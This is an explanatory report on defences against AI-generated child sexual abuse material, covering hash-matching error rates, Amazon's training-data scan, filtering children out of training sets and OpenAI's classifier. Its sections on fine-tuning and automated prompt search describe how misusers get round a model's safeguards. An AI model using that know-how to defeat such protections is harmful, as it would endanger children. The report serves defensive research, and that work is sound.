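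Steinebach mentions an even lower false positive rate, fewer than one in a trillion with under 2% of copies missed, which he attributes to an NCMEC study. He suspects that this claim mixes test results with mathematical assumptions.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published their own test of PhotoDNA in 2026, using 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces because abuse images often contain faces. They found at least 4,629 photographs that were duplicates of others or looked very similar. They counted how many of these PhotoDNA failed to match, and how many matches it made between photographs that clearly differed.

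| Source of the figure | Images | Copies missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design target from 2008 | None | At most 1% | At most 1 in 50 billion |
| Claim that Steinebach attributes to NCMEC | Not stated | Under 2% | Under 1 in 1 trillion |
| Steinebach, threshold 150 | 2,000 similar group photographs, compressed | 1.2% | None found |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, threshold 150 | 202,599 celebrity faces | 24.1% | 0.001% |
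| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, threshold 175 | 202,599 celebrity faces | 17.8% | 0.03% |

The miss rates differ so much partly because the tests defined a copy differently. Steinebach made his copies by compressing the originals. The Leuven researchers also counted photographs with a different colour filter, or of the same person in a very close pose. PhotoDNA is meant to find copies of a listed picture, and a second photograph taken a moment later is arguably not a copy. The 24% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many ordinary copies PhotoDNA misses, but it is evidence that a 99% detection rate does not hold for everything a person would call the same picture.

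A false positive rate can be counted per image or per comparison. At the threshold of 150, one pair of different faces matched. Counted per image, that is two in 202,599, or about one in 100,000, which is far worse than the claimed one in 50 billion. But 202,599 images form about 20.5 billion pairs, so the rate per comparison was one in 20.5 billion. If the claim refers to comparisons, this result is within a factor of three of it, and one false match is too little evidence to establish a difference that small. At the threshold of 175, there were 32 false matches, or about one in 640 million comparisons, which is worse than the claimed rate whether it refers to images or comparisons.

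The 2008 target is a rate per image, which is also the rate that matters to a developer. Every picture is compared with every entry on the list, so a longer list creates more chances for a false match. Suppose the true rate were one false match in 50 billion comparisons and the list had 10 million entries, both figures invented for illustration. About one innocent picture in 5,000 would be falsely matched, or a million in a set of 5 billion.

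Steinebach's clean results are consistent with this. His larger test compared 600 photographs with a set of 160,000, about 96 million comparisons, and the closest pair of different photographs had a distance of 221. A test of that size would normally miss an error that happens once in billions of comparisons. His pictures also showed everyday scenes, while celebrity portraits tend to share a layout, with one face in the middle. The Leuven researchers found no false matches in a separate set of pictures without people.

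No one knows whether the error rate on faces also holds for abuse images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that celebrity portraits are a narrow sample and that real CSAM may give somewhat lower error rates. They asked organisations with access to CSAM to help them test this, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper.

In reply to academics who opposed scanning in the EU, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection argued that critics predicted mass false alarms from PhotoDNA years ago and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized." Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel think services limit wrong accusations by setting strict thresholds, having people check the matches and allowing appeals. These positions are compatible, because a service whose staff discard false matches can run PhotoDNA for years without a scandal even if the matching itself isn't nearly perfect.

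### Amazon's scan of public web data

Amazon has published the most detailed figures for a developer's scan of training data. In 2025 it checked images and videos from the public web before using them to train its AI models. Amazon says it flagged 1,098,047 items as possible CSAM, removed them from the data and reported them to NCMEC. People later reviewed the flagged items and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60% of the flagged items, were false positives.

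The precision follows directly:

4,376 / 1,098,047 ≈ 0.4%, or one correct flag in 251

Amazon used hash matching. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg an automatic tool had compared the content with a database of known abuse material involving real victims. The spokesperson said, "We intentionally use an over-inclusive threshold for scanning," and acknowledged that this produces a high percentage of false positives. Amazon hasn't published the threshold, the hash function or the size of the database.

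The 99.60% is the share of flags that were wrong, which is different from the false positive rate. Calculating that rate requires the total number of items, and Amazon says only that it scanned "billions." Here are two assumed totals:

| Assumed number of items scanned | False positive rate | Permitted items per false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | about 0.055% | about 1,800 |
| 5 billion | about 0.022% | about 4,600 |

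Both totals are assumptions, and the real one could lie outside this range. With either total, the scan correctly passed more than 99.9% of permitted items, but nearly every flag was wrong because confirmed items were so rare. They would make up about one in 457,000 of the 2 billion items, or one in 1.1 million of the 5 billion. To find the same 4,376 items with half of its flags correct, Amazon would have needed a false positive rate about 250 times lower.

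The loose threshold made sense for cleaning the data but was much less suitable for reporting, and Amazon caused a dispute by reporting every flag to NCMEC before anyone had reviewed it. Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, written for services that match intimate images, recommends more human review when a service sets its matching to miss as few images as possible.

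Amazon handles its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, differently, using Thorn's Safer to find matches and human reviewers to verify them. In 2025 it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts. Amazon doesn't say how many matches the reviewers rejected, so nobody can calculate the precision of the matching or compare it fairly with the training data scan.

The number of listed images that Amazon's scan missed is also unknown. The published figures are equally consistent with a detection rate of 90%, which would mean it missed about 490, and a rate of 50%, which would mean it missed another 4,376. An over-inclusive threshold should reduce such misses, but it does not help find abuse images that were never on the list. The 4,376 confirmed items are therefore a minimum for what the data contained.

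In an April 2026 letter to US senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said it had added filters that "substantially reduce the false positive rate." It didn't give the new rate. It also didn't say whether the filters cause the scan to miss more abuse images, which outsiders would need to know before calling the change an improvement. Filters that remove only obvious mistakes, such as pictures of products, could greatly raise precision while missing few additional abuse images.

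### Why a new image has no match

Before software can match an image, somebody has to find the image, verify that it is CSAM and add its hash to a list. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, when the company identifies new abuse material, it may create a hash and add it to its own collection, and it also contributes hashes to NCMEC's database. Other companies can then use those hashes to find copies.

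A newly generated image has not been through this process. It may show the same kind of abuse as thousands of listed images, or even resemble a listed victim, but its pattern of light, dark and edges is new, so its hash will normally be far from every hash on the list. Loosening the threshold wouldn't solve this, because it would mostly flag more pictures that happen to share a layout with a listed one, as in Ofcom's hamburger example.

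Once a child protection body has verified a generated image, matching works on it as it does on a photograph, and NCMEC keeps a list of AI-generated CSAM for this purpose. Listing an image makes it harder to share again, but doesn't protect against new images from the same generator, which a user can make within seconds. Matching could catch new output only if the generator reproduced a listed training image almost exactly.

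Hash matching is therefore most useful before anything has been generated, on training data and on pictures that users upload for editing. It also spares people from viewing the same material again. Dalins and colleagues point out that an investigator has to view each copy the software fails to recognise. They conservatively estimate that Australian law enforcement has hundreds of thousands of these repeat exposures a year.

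## Removing whole categories of images before training

List matching and classifiers can remove many abuse images from a training set, and Thiel's audit showed that this is necessary. But even a generator trained on a perfectly cleaned set may combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography, so some developers also remove images that are lawful to hold. In concept filtering, the developer removes every training image that shows a chosen subject, so that the model doesn't learn to depict it. The obvious subjects to filter are sexual content and children. A perfect filter for either would also remove CSAM, which shows both.

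### Sexual content, children, or everybody

In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), a coalition of companies and nonprofits, Thorn considers an early version of Stable Diffusion, widely used to make AI-generated CSAM, uniquely risky. This is partly because its training data included abuse images, and partly because the data combined explicit pictures of adults with ordinary pictures of minors. Removing either of these last two categories before training would have eliminated that combination.

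The most drastic option is to remove all images of people. Creţu and colleagues cite GLIDE, an earlier generator whose developers did this and then couldn't get the model to draw any person. This protects strongly against misuse through prompts, but few customers would want an image generator that can't draw people.

Removing sexual content limits most users less than removing images of children. Unlike removing images of children, it should also give adults some protection, because a model trained without nudity is probably worse at making a fake nude of a real person. But sexual content is hard to define. A filter has to draw a line among swimwear, breastfeeding, medical pictures and Renaissance paintings, and a strict filter removes many harmless pictures of people.

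Creţu and colleagues tested removing images of children partly because "person under 18" is narrower and less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition covers photographs, drawings and pictures that show only part of a child's body, since a model can learn from all of these. Children can still be hard to recognise, however, and a generator that can't draw them is no use for picture books or school brochures.

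### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI chose to keep images of children and filter out explicit ones when it trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, wrote to users that "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. NSFW ("not safe for work") is the industry's usual term for explicit material. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company trained the model on part of LAION-5B after removing adult content with LAION's automatic filter. Birhane and colleagues had already judged LAION's labels unreliable in an earlier dataset.

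The filter also removed many images that were not pornographic. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), published a few weeks later, says the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company loosened the filter, trained the model further and released the result as version 2.1. Some users also objected to losing explicit images. Fortune (2022) reports that version 2.0 also made pictures of celebrities harder to generate, but Mostaque attributed this to a change in how the tool encodes data and said the company had not filtered out celebrities.

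Filtering reduced the model's ability to make explicit images but didn't eliminate it. Creţu and colleagues cite two later studies in which Stable Diffusion 2 models still produced sexually explicit content. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares three generations of Stable Diffusion and finds a strong association between filtering out explicit training images and less explicit use. It also notes that changes in the models' design or in users' preferences may have contributed.

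Anyone who wanted explicit images could stay with the older version, so if people made fewer of them with the new model, that may be partly because they made them elsewhere. Fortune reported that the older version was still built into other applications in 2023.

### The 2024 principles and what developers say they do

In April 2024 nine companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to child safety principles from Thorn and All Tech Is Human (Thorn, 2024). The accompanying guidelines contain both broad principles and detailed recommendations, and a company could commit to the principles alone.

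Under the principle on training data, companies should address the risk of combining depictions of children with adult sexual content, by whatever method they choose. The detailed recommendation is to keep the two apart when training open-source models. Thorn asks only for "best efforts", but rates the expected effect as significant. The recommendation doesn't cover closed models, presumably because their developers can also check requests and outputs. Thorn's wording is stricter for models designed to make people look younger, whose training data should contain no adult sexual content.

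Companies' own promises vary in the same way. Meta (2024) said it would apply the principles "as appropriate". Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* explicitly promises to separate children from adult sexual content in the training data for its image, video and audio models.

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), written for Thorn, collects companies' accounts of their own practices. Thorn did not verify these accounts. The table combines some of them with Stability AI's promise and a 2026 statement by Runway.

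| Company | What it says about its training data |
|---|---|
| Metaphysic | Separates sexual content from pictures of children |
| Runway | Doesn't train on sexual content involving minors or adults |
| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity, but offers no image generator of its own |
| Stability AI | Has promised to separate children from adult sexual content |
| Google | Removes CSAM using hash matching and classifiers |
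| Meta | Filters out CSAM, except in datasets that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms with their own screening |
| OpenAI | Removes CSAM and other harmful content |

Metaphysic, which makes video effects for film studios, gives the clearest account of separating the two subjects in practice. It says its detector for sexual content is around 95% accurate and its tools for estimating age do less well. Accuracy is a weak measure here, because a detector that never flags anything is also 95% accurate if 95% of the dataset is harmless. Metaphysic's task is also unusually easy, because studios supply its data and people review every item. A developer with billions of web images can't have people review each one.

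Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, warns that more companies need a way to deal with the combination of children and adult content. It also warns that general adult-content filters can miss CSAM, which may look different from commercial pornography. A developer that removes nudity therefore still needs tools made for finding CSAM.

### How many children a filter can find

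Companies made these promises before anyone had tested whether removing images of children from training data would stop a generator from combining children with sexual content. Creţu and colleagues published such a test in December 2025. They first examined detection, because a filter can remove only the images of children that it detects.

The researchers compared more than 20 methods to detect children in images. Some estimate age from a face, or from a face and body. Others are general models that answer a written question about the picture. The researchers also searched captions for words about children, had a language model read the captions, and combined these methods. They tested the methods on two sets of images that people had already labelled. One had 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a dataset of captioned web images, and 1,675 of them showed a child. The other had 2,000 pictures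 from LAION-Face, a collection of web images with faces, and 237 of them showed a child. The researchers left out the few pictures on which the labellers disagreed.

This table gives the method with the highest detection rate for each kind of information:

| Test set | Information used | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
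| CC3M | Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Picture | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

Captions alone are unreliable for finding images of children because they often don't mention that a person is a child. Searching the CC3M captions for "child" and "children" found only about 11% of the images that showed a child.

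The combined methods flag a picture if either check flags it, so they find more children but also include the false alarms from both checks. The method with the highest detection rate on CC3M also searched for words inside other words, so a caption containing "celebration" would count as a mention of a child because "brat" was on the word list. That method caught about two percentage points more than another method, which caught 91.7% with half the false positive rate (17.5%).

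The best method on LAION-Face would have cost too much to run on the whole dataset. The researchers instead filtered both datasets with the method that had done best on CC3M, which caught only 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face. They estimated how many were left by applying the detection rates to the full datasets:

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
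| Estimated images of children | about 161,000 | about 4.1 million |
| Detection rate of the filter used | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of all images removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Estimated images of children left | about 9,800 | about 519,000 |

On these figures, roughly three out of four images that the filter removed from CC3M showed no child. The estimates for LAION-Face are less certain because they are based on only 237 labelled images of children.

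The larger the dataset, the more images of children a filter misses. If 7% of the images in a set of two billion show children, as in CC3M, a filter that detects 93.9% of them misses more than 8 million. Checking all two billion images one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. A developer can shorten this by dividing the work among many computers, but has to pay for them.

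### What the filtered models could still draw

The researchers could not lawfully try to generate CSAM, so they used a harmless proxy concept, a child wearing glasses. The glasses stand in for sexual conduct. Like nudity, they can affect how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer sees that person as a child.

Creţu and colleagues trained generators from scratch on the full and filtered versions of each dataset. They used the same training method, starting weights and data order for both, so that differences in the results would come from the filter. They then tried to obtain pictures of a child wearing glasses, and 1,135 people recruited online judged the results. Each rater saw 12 pictures from a single experiment, which kept them from comparing one model with another. A rating counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing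 glasses.

Their measure of protection is the number of attempts a user needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

and the measure is the smallest *n* for which this reaches 0.95. If half of all attempts succeed, a user needs 5. If one in a hundred succeeds, a user needs 299.

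The researchers derive this measure from a broader idea of security. They add the time needed to alter the model to the time the attempts take, and call a defence adequate against a given kind of misuse if the total exceeds some very long period, such as 20 years. A closed-weight model therefore needs a defence that takes an enormous number of attempts to get past. Altering an open-weight model should take about as much work as training a new one.

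The filtered models fell far short of this standard. A user needed 12 attempts with the CC3M model and 9 with the LAION-Face model. When the researchers automated the search for better prompts, these fell to 9 and 7 attempts. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22 to 24% per attempt. Someone prepared to commit a serious crime is unlikely to give up after a dozen failures.

Filtering clearly affected individual pictures. It lowered raters' confidence that a picture showed a child wearing glasses by 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for the CC3M model and by 2.1 points for the LAION-Face model. The children also looked older. In successful pictures, their average apparent age was about seven and a half with the unfiltered models and about 15 with the filtered ones, or about 14 with the automated search on LAION-Face. After adjusting for differences in style and image quality,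 the researchers put the increase at six years or more in every test of the filtered models as trained.

They don't establish why this happened. A likely reason is that the filter missed teenagers more often than small children, so the models learned mostly from images of teenagers. A sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM, so the shift doesn't make the output acceptable. But the count of attempts treats an apparent 6-year-old and an apparent 16-year-old as equal successes, so it probably understates how much harder the filter made it to depict young children.

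### Further training undoes the filter

People who download an open-weight model can fine-tune it, or train it further, to teach it subjects the original developer left out. When Creţu and colleagues did this to their filtered models, the protection nearly disappeared. The CC3M model then needed one more attempt than the unfiltered version, and the LAION-Face model needed no more. The children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models. Raters were also still slightly less confident in the pictures, by 0.9 points for CC3M and 0.4 for LAION-Face.

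The researchers also adapted filtered and unfiltered models to depict particular real children, because offenders adapt models this way to target specific victims. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of model. The test was small, with 120 pictures of three children. Only five people on the research side judged the pictures, because the team thought it unethical to show them to outside raters. The test could have missed a modest effect, but there is little reason to expect a large one.

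Better detection would not fix this. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tested an early version of Stable Diffusion on a Pokémon character introduced in November 2022, after that version was trained, so its training data could not have included the character. Prompts alone never produced the character. After further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. Its name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have affected the results, so the researchers also tried a scrambled version of the name. With the most successful form of further training, the result was 85 out of 100.

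Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering helps closed-weight models only a little and gives open-weight models "no protection". The latter is a fair judgement about the public at large, because one capable person can alter a model and share it with everyone else, though it is slightly too strong for someone who downloads a model and lacks the skill or patience to alter it.

A filter for an open-weight model would need to be paired with a defence against further training. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes a 2025 method that made generators resist a limited amount of further training on explicit images while still letting them learn from harmless ones. Child safety needs a more selective defence, ideally one that lets people train a model further on children or on adult sexual content, but not on both. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on open problems in preventing AI-generated CSAM,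 researchers have hardly explored this. Many existing defences must also be trained on the material they are meant to block, and few researchers can lawfully hold CSAM.

### Mothers and playgrounds

A filter that removes children also removes whatever appears alongside them. Creţu and colleagues looked at playgrounds, mothers and women in general.

The model trained on filtered LAION-Face images became much worse at generating playgrounds, and raters' confidence that its pictures showed one fell by 2.3 points. There was no significant drop with CC3M. The researchers think the difference comes from the datasets. Every LAION-Face picture contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed nearly all of the playgrounds. CC3M also has pictures without people, which may have included enough empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

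Raters judged the generated mothers to be 12.5 years older after filtering with the CC3M model and 8.8 years older with the LAION-Face model, probably because photographs of young mothers tend to include their children. The filtered LAION-Face model also produced more mothers and women who looked like paintings or other artwork. But the filtered CC3M model was better than the unfiltered one at producing a recognisable adult woman when asked for a mother.

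A developer who checked only a standard measure of image quality would miss changes like these, because that measure hardly changed after filtering. The researchers also trained models with filters that wrongly removed fewer images, but this didn't solve the problem. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older, but on CC3M the new filter made playgrounds harder to generate and mothers more often stylised.

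Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to restore some of the lost ability, because more images of playgrounds would remain after filtering. But they expect the shift in how women look to persist, because a filter that removes images of young mothers more often than images of old ones skews a dataset of any size.

### The case for filtering

Even with a weak filter, misuse takes more attempts, which helps most on a closed service, where the developer sees each one. Suppose monitoring has a one-in-five chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others. A user who needs 3 attempts has a 51% chance of going unnoticed, while a user who needs 12 has a 7% chance. These figures are invented, and real attempts by one person resemble each other, so the benefit would be smaller. Creţu and colleagues also point out that offenders can spread attempts over several accounts. But they tested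 filtering on its own, and call for research on how it works with other defences.

Filtering also makes some of the output less useful to an offender, partly by raising apparent ages. For some kinds of prompt, raters were also significantly more likely to see the filtered models' pictures of children as artwork or dolls than as photographs. This effect was inconsistent, and the benefit is modest because some offenders may prefer drawings, which they may expect to carry less legal risk. Still, with fewer realistic pictures, investigators would have fewer to mistake for photographs of a real child.

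The most hopeful argument is that better detection might leave too few images for a model to learn the subject at all. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that text-to-image models need 200 to 600 training images of a particular face or art style before they can imitate it. *Position* reports a small demonstration in which a model combined two subjects effectively once it had enough training data.

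Nobody knows whether a similar threshold exists for children as a group. If it were 600 images, and it were the same for every dataset, a filter would need these detection rates:

| Dataset | Estimated images of children | Detection rate needed to leave 600 |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 161,000 | 99.6% |
| LAION-Face | 4.1 million | 99.985% |
| Two billion images, 7% with children | 140 million | 99.9996% |

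The calculation is only illustrative. One person's face is a much narrower subject than childhood, and a model may learn about children from teenagers, drawings and young-looking adults. The threshold could depend on the share of such images in the dataset rather than their number, which would make large datasets easier to protect. But if it depends on the number, a filter that works on a small dataset can fail badly on a large one.

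Creţu and colleagues suggest studying which pictures of children a model learns from when it learns to draw them. A distant figure on a beach may contribute very little, in which case a detector could concentrate on clear pictures and let some of the others through. Kale and colleagues list the effect of partial cleaning as an open problem. They say that preventing CSAM would call for strong guarantees, ideally mathematical ones, but filtering currently provides none.

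### From small models to commercial ones

The experimental models were much smaller than commercial ones and produced small, low-resolution pictures. Their largest training set had 34 million images, while commercial developers use billions. Creţu and colleagues argue that their results are therefore conservative, because the same filter misses more images of children in a larger dataset, and a larger model is better at combining subjects. They expect misuse to take fewer attempts at larger scale, and point out that the number of attempts fell from CC3M to LAION-Face.

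The argument is plausible, but that comparison is weak evidence for it. LAION-Face is larger than CC3M, but it consists entirely of pictures with faces, and the filter caught a smaller share of the children in it. Any of these differences could explain the fall from 12 attempts to 9. A convincing test would be to train models on different amounts of similar data, with the filter catching the same share of children in each.

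Commercial developers may also have better filters. The main image and language models in the benchmark date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may find more children with fewer false alarms. A rich company can also combine several detectors or pay people to check uncertain cases. So 93.9% is what a university team could achieve with the tools it tested, and others may do better.

Using glasses as the proxy raises more doubt. Some of the children the filter missed were probably wearing glasses, which would have given the models direct examples to learn from, so they didn't need to combine the two concepts. A developer who removes nearly all CSAM leaves far fewer direct examples of the real combination. Glasses also change only a small part of a picture, while sexual content involves bodies and poses that the experiment never tested. Both differences suggest that the real combination could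 be harder for a model than the proxy. The researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that a model's abilities may differ, but they can't lawfully measure the difference.

The experiment also didn't filter out the second subject, so the training sets still contained many adults wearing glasses, just as an unfiltered web dataset contains a lot of adult pornography. This resembles the situation of a developer who removes images of children but keeps sexual content. The results are much less informative about companies such as Runway, which say they remove sexual content, or about a developer who filters both. Two imperfect filters might protect considerably better than one, but this experiment didn't test that.

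The finding about further training is more likely to apply to commercial models. The Pokémon test used a full-sized, publicly downloadable model, and its filter was perfect by design. A cartoon character with one fixed design may well be easier to teach than a broad category of people. But the filtered models in the main experiment did relearn how to depict children, and a larger model is unlikely to be worse at learning from new pictures.

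## Detecting new abuse images of minors

Hash lists can't detect new abuse images, and filtering the training data doesn't reliably prevent them, so a developer also needs a classifier that analyses the image itself. Companies were already using such classifiers when OpenAI published the first model card for one in November 2026, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free software for online safety teams.

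### Two ways to build a detector

François and colleagues describe two designs that companies use. In the first, the developer trains a classifier directly on abuse images verified by a body such as NCMEC or the IWF. The classifier learns whatever visual patterns separate those images from permitted ones. Only a developer with legal access to the images can build it.

The second is a proxy design, which combines a model that detects nudity with one that estimates age. The system flags an image when it finds both nudity and somebody who looks under 18. Developers don't need abuse images to train it, so many more companies can build one.

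A proxy system can miss an abuse image in which the child's face isn't visible, because the age estimator has too little information. It can also miss CSAM without explicit nudity. François and colleagues say that a classifier trained on real CSAM can detect both kinds.

Even when an image shows a face and explicit nudity, the system detects it only if both models classify it correctly, so it can never detect more than the weaker model does. Requiring both models to agree does reduce false alarms, since the system flags an ordinary holiday photograph only if both misclassify it. It helps much less with images that already meet one condition. On a service full of lawful adult pornography, the nudity detector flags nearly everything, so the result depends almost entirely on the age estimator. If the estimator mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, the system wrongly flags about 5% of the images.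 A photograph of a baby in the bath can meet both conditions without being abusive, and so can a Renaissance painting of the Madonna with a naked infant.

A directly trained classifier depends on the abuse images that authorities have already found and verified, so it may do badly on kinds of image that are rare in that collection. Its developer may also find it harder to work out why it flagged an image, because there are no separate nudity and age scores.

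The direct design looks better on balance for anyone who can lawfully build it, mainly because it doesn't depend on a visible face or explicit nudity. This judgement is based on experience and on how the systems work, because there is no public benchmark of abuse images for comparing the two designs. François and colleagues say that a safety engineer typically can't find out which design a vendor uses.

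### Judging age near 18

The law draws a sharp line at an 18th birthday, and nothing in a person's appearance changes on that day. An age estimator that is good enough for most purposes can therefore be poor at this one. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of three years. The table shows how often it would flag people of different ages if the developer flagged everyone with an estimated age below 18, or everyone below 21:

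| True age | Flagged with a cutoff of 18 | Flagged with a cutoff of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 84% | 98% |
| 17 | 63% | 91% |
| 20 | 25% | 63% |
| 25 | 1% | 9% |

In this example, which uses invented error rates, an age estimator with a cutoff of 18 misses more than a third of 17-year-olds but hardly any 10-year-olds. An overall detection rate would hide this difference and depend heavily on how many teenagers were in the test set. Raising the cutoff to 21 catches most of the 17-year-olds but also flags most 20-year-olds. Real errors are unlikely to be this regular.

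People have trouble with the same cases. Analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection set aside some of the LAION-5B images because they couldn't judge the person's age. Police may eventually identify the victim in a photograph and learn their true age, but a person invented by a generator has no true age, so the correct answer in a test set is only the labellers' judgment. When labellers disagree about whether a synthetic person looks 17 or 19, it isn't clear what would count as a classifier error.

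Age is even harder to estimate in drawings. Many styles give adults large eyes, small noses and smooth faces, so an estimator trained on photographs may underestimate their age. It can also overestimate the age of a character who is clearly meant to be a child but is drawn with an adult's proportions.

The developer of an image generator can avoid much of this difficulty by blocking all sexual output, whatever the apparent age of the person shown. Age then matters mainly for deciding how to respond, such as whether to close the account or send a report. A service that hosts lawful adult material can't block all sexual images.

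### What OpenAI released

OpenAI announced its classifier on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, along with warnings for users and support for investigators. Vetted organisations can use it for free through OpenAI's API. ROOST says they must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free review tool, Coop, supports both review and reporting, and connected to the classifier at launch.

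OpenAI used the direct design. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that a partnership with NCMEC allowed OpenAI to train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. NCMEC also helped design the classifier.

The OpenAI model card covers the classifier's architecture, data, definitions, training and intended uses, and how the company chose the version it launched. It also has a section on deduplication, the removal of repeated images, which is important when testing a tool meant to detect new material. If copies of one picture are in both the training data and the test set, the classifier can score well by recognising pictures it has already seen, and its score is then weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar ones.

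The offline evaluation uses labelled images that OpenAI kept out of training to measure how detection and precision change with the threshold. Rodriguez and colleagues say the card gives substantial detail on this trade-off. The online evaluation uses images from a working service, so the mix is realistic, but nobody knows how many abuse images went unflagged. A developer needs both because the offline evaluation is a better guide to how many abuse images are missed, while the online one is a better guide to workload.

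According to ROOST, OpenAI acknowledges that its classifier does less well on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that it hasn't been tested on video. The weakness with the youngest children is surprising, since infants are the easiest people to recognise as minors. One possible reason is that harmless pictures of undressed babies are common, which makes nudity a less useful clue. A proxy system's age estimator should have little trouble with infants, so each design may catch some images the other misses, though using both would produce more false alarms.

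### The signal for AI-generated material

The classifier also separately indicates whether suspected CSAM may be AI-generated. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says it is the first broadly available classifier to do so. The card gives results for both photographic and AI-generated material.

The signal is meant to help with a problem that Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) describes. Investigators prioritize new abuse images, but synthetic images are also new, so as they become more common, photographs of children still in danger become harder to pick out. Thorn suggests that reviewers may need to know both what an image shows and where it probably came from.

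But Thorn also warns investigators not to dismiss an image just because it is detected as AI-generated. The image may have been made from an ordinary photograph of a real child or from a record of actual abuse. A wrong signal would also be dangerous, especially while most CSAM is still photographic. If reviewers had 900 photographs and 100 synthetic images, and the signal were right for 95% of the photographs and 90% of the synthetic images, it would mark 135 images as AI-generated. Of those, 45, or a third, would be photographs of real abuse. With numbers like these, reviewers could use the signal to set the order of review, but it would be reckless to use it to exclude images from review.

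The signal adds almost nothing for a generator's own output, because the developer already knows its model made the picture. It is more useful for uploads and training data.

### What "48% fewer flags" measures

OpenAI estimated that, on uploaded images, its new tool raised 48% fewer flags than its existing tool while catching about the same number of abusive images. OpenAI also said that an image flagged by the new tool was about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first figure. If the old tool flags 100 images and the new one flags 52, with the same number of abusive images among them, precision rises by a factor of 100/52, or about 1.9.

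Neither figure gives the actual precision, which could have doubled from a very low level or a fairly high one:

| Old precision | New precision | Wrong flags per 100 old flags | Wrong flags that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 99 | 51 |
| 10% | 19% | 90 | 42 |
| 40% | 77% | 60 | 12 |

In the first row, reviewers still spend nearly all their time on harmless pictures. In the last row, the number of wrong flags falls by 80%. The old precision can't have been much above 52%, because a higher value would put the new precision above 100%.

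The comparison also isn't evidence that the new classifier finds more abuse. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), a summary of the announcement, makes this point and says the images had been uploaded to ChatGPT. The comparison would look just as good if both tools missed the same abusive images. OpenAI could presumably have lowered the new classifier's threshold instead, so that it flagged as many images as the old one and found more of the abusive ones.

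The 48% shouldn't be quoted as a comparison between OpenAI's and Thorn's products, because the "existing tool" could be either company's or some combination. OpenAI had said in *Combating online child sexual exploitation* that it ran Thorn's classifier on uploaded content and also used its own models to detect abuse.

Uploads also differ from generated images. They come from all of a service's users and include screenshots, documents and family photographs. Generated images look different and have a different base rate of abuse images, so a developer who wants to screen a generator's output would have to measure precision on that output separately.

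### Results from early partners

Newsroom America summarises results reported by three companies that tried the classifier before launch. Each figure is a share of something different, so the three can't be compared directly.

| Company | Reported result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% as novel CSAM | High-confidence flags |
| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four led to a ban | Flagged cases |
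| SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools | The classifier detected 90% | Cases of drawings or animations that sexualise children |

The fal figure is a precision at a high-confidence threshold, so it doesn't measure how many abuse images scored below that threshold. It's impressive for novel material, and fal's business makes it the most relevant of the three to image generators. Some of the 28% that reviewers didn't confirm as novel CSAM may have been abuse images that were already on a list.

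The reliability of the 72% figure also depends on how many flags fal's reviewers checked. If they confirmed 18 of 25, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 86%. If they checked 2,500 and confirmed the same share, the range would narrow to about 70% to 74%.

The invideo AI figure is more useful as a guide to workload than as a measure of precision. It suggests that staff at a similar service would look at about four cases for each ban. It isn't strictly a precision, because a ban is a decision about an account and one case may contain many images. A reviewer may also confirm that an image is abusive without finding enough to ban the user, or ban someone for breaking a different rule.

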